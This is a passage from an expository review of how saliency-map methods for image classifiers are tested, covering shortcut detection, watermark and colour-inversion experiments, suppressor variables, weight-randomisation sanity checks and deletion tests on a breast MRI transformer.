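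But the edits covered only a few pictures, and four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the tag can't fully explain the classifier's performance. To look for other explanations, Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the maps of all the horse pictures, using a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. They found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it relied on a tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

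Clustering also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The researchers had made the pictures square by repeating the pixels at the border, and in pictures of aeroplanes this padding was usually plain blue. The network used the padding as evidence for "aeroplane", and changing it strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed this earlier when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by eye.

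The network's behaviour on the tagged horse picture is evidence for LRP. The tag was plainly visible, but the network's map did not highlight it, and removing it barely changed the network's answer. For both classifiers, the map was consistent with the effect of the edit. The comparison isn't quite even, since the researchers used the alpha-beta rule for the network and mainly the epsilon rule for the Fisher vector classifier. It also provides little evidence of how often LRP would highlight a conspicuous mark that a model does not treat as a sign of the class.

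### The same watermark in three kinds of training

To measure this, Clark and colleagues took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and made a translucent, light-coloured watermark with a logo and text. In one version of the dataset, the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was a useful clue to the class. In a second version it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. For each version, the researchers trained small convolutional networks on five random divisions of the data, with five different starting points for each division.

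They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen dog picture a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
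| Unrelated to the class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows a model relying on a shortcut. It performed best where the watermark was still a clue and much worse where it wasn't. The model in the second row performed about equally well everywhere.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark: the epsilon and alpha-beta versions of LRP, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which approximates Shapley values using gradients) and deconvolution, a close relative of guided backpropagation. For each map they divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average score of all pixels. A ratio of 2 means that the watermark, which covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, received about 24 per cent of the total score.

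If the maps mainly reflected a learned clue, the ratio should be much higher for the first model than for the other two. If they mainly reflected novelty, only the third model should have a high ratio. If they reflected how much the watermark stands out, which the researchers call salience, all three models should have a high ratio whenever the watermark was present. The table gives the averages for pictures with the watermark.

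| Watermark in training | Deconvolution | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP, epsilon | LRP, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the class | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated to the class | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Absent | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Without the watermark, the ratio for the same area was between 1.0 and 1.2 in every case. A simple edge detector, which uses no model, gave a ratio of about 1.7 for watermarked pictures. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied between pictures.

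Clark and colleagues also found that the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been tied to the class or unrelated to it in training explained 2 or 3 per cent. They conclude that salience is the main influence on the maps and that the maps are "largely independent of the actual model".

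The figure of 2 or 3 per cent understates the effect of training because it pools watermarked pictures with unmarked ones. The models' ratios hardly differ on unmarked pictures, so most of the variation in the pool comes from the watermark's presence. For watermarked pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that training explains roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the variation. That is still not much use to someone with no other model to compare theirs with. Under the alpha-beta rule, the models' average ratios of 2.0 and 1.7 differ by about as much as the ratios of two typical pictures under the same model.

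The watermark affected the third model's output, although the researchers treat this model's high ratios as importance assigned to something it had never learned about. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 on unmarked pictures to 0.85 when most of the dogs and few of the cats had a watermark, so a faithful map should give the watermark some importance. AUROC fell less, to 0.87, when cats and dogs had watermarks equally often, which suggests that the watermark tended to push pictures towards "cat". The size of the drop varied considerably between training runs. The high scores on the watermark may be partly right for this model, even though it had not learned to use the watermark as a shortcut.

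This defence is incomplete, because the maps also give the wrong order for how much the models depend on the watermark. Adding watermarks to a random half of the test pictures lowered AUROC by 7 points for the first model, 3 for the third and less than 1 for the second. AUROC is an indirect measure of how much the output depends on the watermark, but by this measure the first model depended on it most. Yet all five methods gave the watermark more importance in the third model than in the first.

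The analysis also discarded the sign of every score. LRP gives positive relevance to what supports a class and negative relevance to what counts against it, and Lapuschkin and colleagues relied on this when they interpreted the tag as evidence for "horse". If the watermark pushed the first model towards "dog" and the third towards "cat", signed maps could have shown it in opposite colours, but the ratio would have hidden the difference. Clark and colleagues removed the signs because they wanted a measure of general importance that did not depend on the class. Their conclusion therefore covers only where the maps are bright, and signed maps might separate the models better.

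The experiment also differs from the horse case. It used small neural networks trained from scratch, whereas the classifier that relied on the copyright tag was a Fisher vector classifier. Clark and colleagues took their alpha and beta values from the earlier study's neural network, which did not rely on the tag. Their watermark was large and often lay across the animal, while the tag was a bit of text in a corner.

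### Inverted colours and altered lightness

The strongest evidence against the maps comes from changing how the images were stored without changing how they looked. Image files usually store black as 0 and the brightest value as 1. Clark and colleagues reversed this, so that 1 meant darkest, and trained new models. The AUROC stayed almost exactly the same. The model trained with the class-tied watermark scored 0.92 when the watermark indicated the class and 0.78 when it was equally common on cats and dogs.

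The result reversed for LRP's epsilon rule and Gradient SHAP, which now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, for all three kinds of training. Integrated gradients did the same for the models that had seen watermarks in training. Any of these maps would have led an engineer away from the watermark in a model that depended on it. The alpha-beta rule and deconvolution still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present.

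The formula for the epsilon rule may explain this. It multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, so pixels with values near 0 get almost no relevance. The watermark is light, so its pixels have values near 1 in the usual coding and near 0 in the reversed one. Gradient SHAP measures importance from a baseline of zeros, which is a black picture in the usual coding and a white one in the reversed coding. A pale watermark differs little from the white baseline.

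Better settings might therefore avoid part of the problem. Sarpong and Commey call a baseline of zeros "almost always wrong" for images and recommend a blurred or average image instead. LRP's developers also knew that zeros were a problem. For networks that play video games on a black background, Lapuschkin and colleagues switched to a rule for the lowest layer that uses only the weights, because black pixels would otherwise have received no relevance. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), a follow-up by the same group, recommends different rules for different layers.

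LRP's developers do not seem to have published a reply to Clark and colleagues, but this would be a natural one. Clark and colleagues answer it in advance by saying that they deliberately kept the default settings of common software packages. They argue that people looking for an unknown flaw cannot tune a method until it highlights the right object, because they do not know beforehand what that object is. This is a fair defence of the experiment, although choosing a more sensible baseline does not require such knowledge. The reversed colours show that several popular defaults depend on an arbitrary convention for storing pictures, but not that every possible setting does.

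A second study, by Clark and colleagues, altered whole pictures. It used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In one version they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles, which made lightness a clue to the class. In another they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened a quarter, and in a third they gave all pictures the same spread of lightness. The model trained with the clue had an AUROC of 0.97 when lightness still indicated the class and 0.64 when it did not.

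This test measured how much of a map's total importance went to the lightness values. Every method except deconvolution gave lightness a larger share in brighter pictures and a smaller share in darker ones, regardless of how the model was trained. This suggests the maps were not faithful, because darkness was just as informative as brightness for the model trained with the clue. Deconvolution gave more sensible results: for that model, it gave lightness more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures, and for the other two models it showed no noticeable difference.

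Clark and colleagues suspect that other successes of saliency maps have the same weakness, since brain lesions often stand out from the tissue around them. They concede that the maps also depend somewhat on what the model learned and how novel a feature is, and that the maps may have given the cats and dogs at least as much importance as the watermark. The group's earlier benchmark, *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), found that popular methods were often no better than random maps or edge detectors at picking out the informative parts of a picture.

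### An input that is useful but uninformative

When a model was trained with the watermark on half the images in each class, the watermark carried no information about the class, but the model may still have used it. A model that can locate the watermark can subtract it from the image of the animal underneath. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, meaning one that is unrelated to the label but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

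Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain the idea with two numbers, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same construction. Let the label $z$ be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let $d$ be a disturbance that has nothing to do with the label. The model receives

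$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

and the best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$ and is always right. On its own, $x_2$ is useless for telling cats from dogs. Without it, though, the model has only the noisy $x_1$. If $d$ follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2, guessing from the sign of $x_1$ is right only 69 per cent of the time.

For a cat with a disturbance of 5, the inputs are $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 5$, and the output is −1, the correct answer. LRP with $\epsilon = 0$ and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros both give $x_1$ a score of 4 and $x_2$ a score of −5. Ignoring the sign, the larger score goes to $x_2$, which has no connection with the label.

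Whether that score is wrong depends on the intervention one has in mind. If someone sets $x_2$ to zero and leaves $x_1$ alone, as occlusion does, the output jumps from −1 to 4 and the answer changes to "dog", so the model depends on $x_2$. If instead the disturbance itself disappears from the world, $x_1$ becomes −1, $x_2$ becomes 0, and the output is still −1. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use a nearly identical example to question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature.

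Haufe, who also worked on the watermark study, and colleagues argue that a map should highlight a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the label, because people already read maps this way. A doctor who learns that age mattered to a model's diagnosis will assume that age is linked to the disease. But the disease may depend only on blood pressure, which rises with age, and the model may be using age to work out whether a patient's blood pressure is high for someone that old. A developer who mistook age for a shortcut and removed it would make the model worse, just as removing $x_2$ would cut the accuracy in the example from 100 to 69 per cent.

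Most popular methods fail by this standard. Wilming and colleagues calculated the scores for a slightly more general version of the example and found that the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and the usual form of Shapley values all give the suppressor some importance. Tests that remove features and measure the loss of accuracy also give it some importance, so a method that ignored suppressors would score worse on them. Some of the evidence for this criticism comes from one of LRP's developers, Klaus-Robert Müller, who worked on *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an experiment in which most methods highlighted suppressors.

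The opposing view is that a map should describe the model, and the model does depend on $x_2$. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. Applicants who want to know why a model made a decision about them need scores that are true to the model, while biologists looking for genes related to a disease need scores that are true to the data. The paper compares two kinds of Shapley values. One changes inputs independently of each other, and the other fills in hidden inputs with values that usually accompany the visible ones. The first kind was better for changing a model's prediction, and in one experiment the second kind found more of the features that really mattered in the biological data.

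An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model. By that standard, a high score for $x_2$ is correct, and a bright watermark might also be correct if the model had learned to subtract it. Clark and colleagues looked for signs of such subtraction. If it were the main influence on the maps, the watermark should have received more importance in the model trained with unrelated watermarks than in the model trained without any, but it received less. The model trained with unrelated watermarks may still have subtracted them. Its AUROC hardly changed when watermarks appeared, which is expected whether it had learned to subtract them or to ignore them.

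Some methods do give suppressors a score of zero. One of them, the pattern method, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. In the example, the output equals $z$. Its covariance with $x_2$ is zero, because $d$ is unrelated to $z$, and its covariance with $x_1$ is 1. But if the data contained a third input that was an exact copy of $z$ and the model did not use it, that input's covariance with the output would also be 1, so the pattern method would highlight it as strongly as $x_1$. A developer would then see a shortcut that the model does not use. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes a similar flaw in Shapley values that follow the correlations in the data, which can give importance to an input with no effect on the model. The alternative is to change correlated inputs independently, but this produces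 combinations that were rare or absent in the model's training data.

Testing separately whether the model depends on a feature and whether the feature is associated with the label avoids the choice. Changing $x_2$ alone changes the model's output, but a statistical test shows no association between $x_2$ and the label, so $x_2$ is a suppressor. The ignored copy of $z$ is associated with the label, but changing it does not affect the output. Clark and colleagues point to work in brain imaging that combines a model with such statistical tests. A feature that passes both tests could still be either a shortcut or a genuine sign of the class. Telling these apart takes someone who knows, for example, that copyright tags have nothing to do with horses.

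## Saliency maps of networks whose weights have been randomised

In the experiments with snow, stickers and watermarks, researchers picked one feature and checked whether the map highlighted it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a cruder test that needs no such feature. Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If someone replaces them with random numbers, the network no longer recognises anything, and a map that looks the same as before can't be explaining what the network had learned. (Julius Adebayo later led the study of tagged X-rays as well.)

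### Random weights and shuffled labels

The test usually starts with the top layer of the network, which computes the logits. Researchers draw a map for a picture, replace that layer's weights with random numbers and draw the map again. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random, comparing each new map with the original. In a variant, they randomise one layer and leave the rest trained. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 steps, and on small networks that recognised handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

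A companion test randomises the training labels instead of the weights, so a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7. The researchers train a network on these labels until it gives the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of the training pictures. It can only do this by memorising them, and on new pictures it does no better than chance. If its saliency map of a new digit matches the map from a network trained on the correct labels, the map can't be showing how a digit's shape relates to its label.

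Adebayo and colleagues used several measures to compare maps. Spearman correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, with or without the signs of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and a third measure compares the directions of edges. Comparing gradient maps with pure noise gave average scores within 0.002 of zero on every measure, so a clearly positive score means that some of the original map remained after randomisation.

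Adebayo and colleagues counted the gradient map and Grad-CAM as passing because they changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM to produce a sharper map. In one example, a network was trained to estimate a child's age from the bones in an X-ray of the hand. Guided backpropagation drew virtually the same hand for the trained network and for one with completely random weights.

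Part of this stability came from a bug in the original code, which kept the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed the bug, which may also have affected the X-ray comparison. With their own code, Sixt and colleagues still found that guided backpropagation did not depend on the last layer, which distinguishes the classes.

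Methods that multiply a gradient by the pixel's value gave mixed results, because the input image remains visible in the map. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), an LRP map still showed the structure of a bird after the weights in several blocks of the network had been randomised. For a network trained on shuffled digit labels, the map of the gradient multiplied by the input still showed a 3.

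### The resemblance to an edge detector

An edge detector uses no training or classifier, so the outlines it draws can't explain what a classifier does. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge drawings with saliency maps and found some of them strikingly similar. Edges tend to outline the object, so an edge drawing of a bird will show the beak, and someone who expects the network to use the beak may accept the drawing as an explanation. The edge detector in the watermark study also highlighted the watermark.

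A very small network shows where such edges can come from. It slides one filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights across a grey picture, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest to get its output $f$. The gradient for a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge some of them switch, and the gradient changes. The map can therefore show edges even when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

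The stripes, ears and eyes that guided Grad-CAM highlighted on the tiger cat are concepts people understand, but they all have strong edges, so they might well appear in the map even if the network had used something else to choose "tiger cat".

### How guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Most layers of these networks end in a step called a ReLU, which lets positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. Let $y$ be the value that entered a ReLU when the picture went forward through the network, and $R$ the signal returning to it from the layer above. The gradient map passes $R$ on only if $y$ was positive. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced, ignores $y$ and passes $R$ on only if $R$ is positive. Guided backpropagation passes $R$ on only if both are positive, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016)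 explains.

| $y$ (forward) | $R$ (backward) | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing negative signals makes the maps much cleaner, but Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that it also removes most of the information about the class. They computed maps for a photograph of a tabby cat using a trained VGG-16 network. The gradient map was noisy but changed a lot when they computed it for a different class's logit, while the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. They then altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby" (a tall fur hat), and again only the gradient map changed much.

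Their explanation starts with a random network that has one layer of filters. For example, a patch of two pixels, one bright and one dark, has values $(1, 0)$. The network has many copies of four filters, $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and a random weight connects each copy to the logit. Only $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ give a positive result for this patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the copies of these two filters that also have a positive weight. With enough copies, both filters contribute about equally, so the sum is proportional to $(1, 1) + (1, -1) = (2, 0)$, which is a multiple of the original patch. Every class has its own random weights, but guided backpropagation recovers the same patch for all of them.

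In the gradient map, positive and negative weights largely cancel, which leaves noise. Deconvolution also gives noise here, because it includes all four filters, which add up to zero. But many networks use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. That value is usually positive, so the filters that didn't respond to the patch no longer contribute, and deconvolution also reproduces the picture.

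Nie and colleagues show mathematically that when filter weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, the guided backpropagation map approaches the input picture as the number of filters grows. Fewer filters are needed when each covers only a small part of the picture. In a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, the map showed a recognisable cat, but when every hidden unit was connected to the whole picture, even 4,096 units produced only noise.

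After training, the map becomes a partial copy of the image, because first-layer filters mostly respond to edges and patches without edges disappear. In VGG-16, the trained convolutional layers determined which patches remained, and it made almost no difference whether the dense layers at the top were trained or random. A guided backpropagation map can therefore show which parts of an image pass through the early filters without showing why the network predicted one class over the others. For trained networks, this explanation relies on approximations based on VGG-16's weights, so it is weaker than the result for random ones.

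### Why the last layers drop out of other maps

Sixt and colleagues found a similar failure in several versions of LRP and related methods, for a different reason. One version of the alpha-beta rule passes back only positive contributions, so each layer divides the relevance it receives into positive shares. Repeating this layer after layer mixes the relevance until the result hardly depends on where it started.

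Suppose every layer has two neurons. At each step, 80 per cent of the first neuron's relevance goes to the first neuron below and 20 per cent to the second. For the second neuron's relevance, the shares are 40 per cent to the first neuron below and 60 per cent to the second. If the map for "cat" starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and the map for "dog" with all of it on the second, the split after each step is as follows.

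| Steps back | "Cat" map | "Dog" map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 : 0 | 0 : 100 |
| 1 | 80 : 20 | 40 : 60 |
| 2 | 72 : 28 | 56 : 44 |
| 3 | 69 : 31 | 62 : 38 |
| 5 | 67 : 33 | 66 : 34 |

In general, each step multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $c\gamma^{T}$. Multiplying any starting vector $v$ by this matrix gives $c(\gamma^{T}v)$, a multiple of the same pattern $c$. Software rescales a map before displaying it, so the size of the multiple doesn't show.

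On 200 ImageNet images, the affected methods produced almost identical maps for the correct class and a random one, with an SSIM close to 1. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. The alpha-beta rule failed even with its usual settings, which include some negative contributions. Among the modified methods, only DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, did not fail. It lets positive and negative relevance affect each other during the backward pass, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT also failed.

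A common remedy uses the epsilon rule for the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomising the weights then changed the maps, but mainly by making some areas brighter or darker; the details within those areas stayed much the same. Sixt and colleagues concede that this need not matter in every application. For example, if a disease shows up in simple local features throughout a brain scan, a map that depends only on early layers may still be useful.

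*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) criticises the earlier theories for describing such behaviour without predicting anything new. It argues that these maps show the information the network used from the picture, and that people are wrong to read them as importance scores. This would explain why maps that fail the randomisation test can still help people find shortcuts. But someone who sees a beak highlighted in a map will still want to know how much it affected the network's answer.

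### Absolute values and noisy maps

Critics of the test accept its premise that an explanation should depend on the weights. Their objections concern how researchers measure that dependence.

One objection concerns the sign of the scores. Integrated gradients seemed to fail in the original study, but *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method's developers got it to pass by keeping the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the method's rank correlation fell to about zero as soon as the last layer was randomised.

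Removing the signs can make unrelated maps look similar. Suppose a digit is white in a fifth of the pixels and black elsewhere, and is multiplied by two independent sets of normally distributed noise, which stand in for the gradients of two unrelated networks. The two results have a correlation of zero. Without the signs, the correlation is 0.58, because both maps are blank wherever the picture is black. The criticism that a method ignores the weights therefore does not fit integrated gradients well, although people who look at unsigned maps will still see the same digit in both.

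SSIM has a different weakness. For two patches $A$ and $B$ from the maps being compared, it multiplies a term that compares their average scores by a term that compares their patterns. The second term is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

where cov is the covariance, var the variance and $c$ a small constant. Noise has an expected covariance of zero with anything, which makes this term tiny. In this test a low similarity is a good result, so a method can improve its score by adding noise to its maps. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, so the gradient map's good score doesn't show that it explains the network better than a cleaner map would.

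### What survives when the top layers become random

Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop LRP, also argue that randomising the weights from the top layer down leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers do not respond to a pixel, no later layer can respond to it, whatever its weights. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a low score both before and after the later layers are randomised. In their experiments with VGG-16, a lake and an area of grass had low scores in both maps.

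Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose one group of inputs to a neuron is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and the random weights give the strong group a positive total. The weak group's total then has only about a 3 per cent chance of being at least as large. Regions with strong signals in the last trained layer will therefore probably dominate the map when the layers above it are random.

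Some networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the logits before and after were still strongly correlated. A saliency map that hardly changes may still be faithful to the network if the output has hardly changed either.

These arguments explain why maps should keep some similarity after the weights are randomised, but they don't justify a map that fails to distinguish classes. Sixt and colleagues drew maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same picture and the same trained network, with no randomised weights, and the two maps were nearly identical.

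Binder and colleagues also note that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient map and integrated gradients at finding regions that lowered the prediction when blurred. But blurring removes edges, so this comparison may favour maps that highlight edges, and deletion tests have other problems. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

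### Pictures with only one thing to highlight

An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A trained network and one with random weights might both respond mainly to that digit, in which case correct maps for the two networks would look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task confounds the test, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researchers use. Similar maps may therefore be due to the task rather than the saliency method.

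They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In another, they placed two photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes while ignoring the other. With both the gradient map and guided backpropagation, the random network's map highlighted the two photographs, while the trained network's highlighted only the espresso.

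Yona and Greenfeld judged these examples by eye, but the results do show that guided backpropagation can respond to training. This is consistent with the earlier findings, because Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with an entirely random one, so the early layers, which guided backpropagation reflects, differed too. A network trained to ignore baboons may filter them out before the last layer. For a network that recognises both animals and drinks, the method might still produce the same map for "baboon" as for "espresso".

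### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two changes to the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages maps over several noisy copies of the picture to reduce the influence of random speckle. Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random, instead of comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. It assumes that a map of a random function should be less orderly. A method that always produces noise would score poorly on this test but well if the maps were compared using SSIM.

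The choice of similarity measure still matters in recent work. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a network for medical images that produces its own map along with its answer. After full randomisation, the 10 per cent of regions with the highest scores in the old and new maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what one would expect by chance. The cosine similarity between the maps was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure of the test, but this measure is misleading for smooth maps without negative scores. Two unrelated maps whose scores average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, have a cosine similarity of about 0.96.

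Other failures don't depend on which measure is used. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a new method, SplitLRP, by randomising the last three dense layers of VGG-16. The maps barely changed, scoring about 0.99 for similarity of edges and 1.00 for rank correlation.

A resemblance to an edge detector does not prove that a method is faulty either. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces maps that look like edge drawings and compares them with maps from a fully random network on 100 photographs. The correlation was 0.278. Counting only regions with scores above one half, the area highlighted in both maps was only 4 per cent of the area highlighted in at least one. These maps keep some of the picture's structure, but the weights clearly affect which regions they highlight.

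*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a weather model, uses five random networks so that its results don't depend on a single unusual one. It also compares the maps from the trained and random models with the input. This can show whether two maps are similar only because both copy the input, which the original comparison did not rule out.

### A method can pass and still mislead

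*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the randomisation test as a measure of fidelity, its term for faithfulness. Failing the test is evidence against faithfulness, provided that the network's behaviour changed and the measure used to compare the maps is sound. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the weights and print the resulting noise as a map. This map would pass the test because it would change completely whenever the weights changed, even though it would explain nothing.

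The gradient map is a less artificial example. It passed both original tests but fell short on Kim and colleagues' simulated pictures, even under the simplest rules. It also highlighted the text tag on dog photographs whether or not the model relied on the tag.

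## Deleting the highlighted regions of breast MRI scans

Randomising a network's weights can expose a map that ignores the network, but it can't show how well a map ranks the parts of a picture. The most common test of faithfulness tries to measure this by removing the parts, starting with those the map ranks as most important. If the map is faithful, the model's confidence in its answer should fall quickly. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen applied the test to a model that classifies breast MRI scans. When they blacked regions out, Grad-CAM's ranking did barely better than a random order.

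### Deletion and insertion curves

The usual form of the test comes from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. The score is the area under each curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion if the map is faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human judgement, as comparison with hand-drawn boxes does.

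As an example, take a scan cut into four patches. A and B contain a lesion, C and D contain healthy tissue, and the model gives "malignant" a probability of 0.9. With $n$ equal steps and probabilities $p_0, \dots, p_n$, the area is

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

| Patches removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion in the order A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
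| Deletion in the order D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Insertion in the order A, B, C, D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.71 |

A map that ranks A highest gets a deletion score of 0.39, and one that ranks D highest gets 0.71. Deleting D first leaves the same patches visible as inserting A first, so those two curves are mirror images. *READ* (2026), which explains video models, omits least-important-first deletion for this reason. Deleting A first gives new information because it shows whether the lesion is necessary for the model's output, while insertion shows whether the lesion alone is enough.

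The result depends on what replaces a removed pixel, since every pixel in an image file must have some value. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that if they inserted an oval region into a plain grey picture, the network might answer "balloon", so they inserted regions into a blurred picture instead. For deletion they still replaced pixels with a constant colour, because the aim was "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible" and blurring small regions did not do that.

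### Maps made from attention

The breast MRI model is a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. An extra classification token gathers information for the answer. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights, known as attention, are

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

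where $s_j$ is a score that the network computes for token $j$. The weights add up to one, and it is tempting to read them as a saliency map.

Last-layer attention scores each patch by the weight that the classification token gives it in the final layer. But the tokens have already mixed by then, so a patch's weight may not match its contribution. Suppose the classification token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.7 and patch 2 a weight of 0.3, but in the layer below, 90 per cent of the content of patch 1's token came from patch 2, while patch 2's token contained only its own content. Patch 1 then accounts for only 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 of the final mixture, and patch 2 for 0.93. Attention rollout corrects for this by multiplying the weights through all the layers. Poolpol and colleagues point out that rollout still has no theoretical justification, and attention is only part of what a transformer computes.

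Neither kind of map depends on the class, so the map for "malignant" is the same as the map for "no lesion". Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR make the map class-specific by combining attention with the gradient for one class. The study also included Grad-CAM, which treats the patch tokens as the cells of its grid, and HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first.

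### Black patches and masked attention

The dataset had 1,022 samples, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". Poolpol and colleagues used 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The model's accuracy was 57 per cent. It did best on malignant cases, with an AUROC of 0.81, but it identified only 53 per cent of them.

The researchers removed patches in steps of 5 per cent and compared four ways of removing them. The first two replaced the patches with black (−10) or white (10), values that never occurred in the test scans, which had been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The third used each scan's own darkest value. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels alone and sets the removed patch's attention weight to zero throughout the transformer. The other weights increase in proportion so that the total stays the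 same. For example, if three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first leaves 0.6 and 0.4.

The deletion scores, averaged over the three classes, were as follows. Lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
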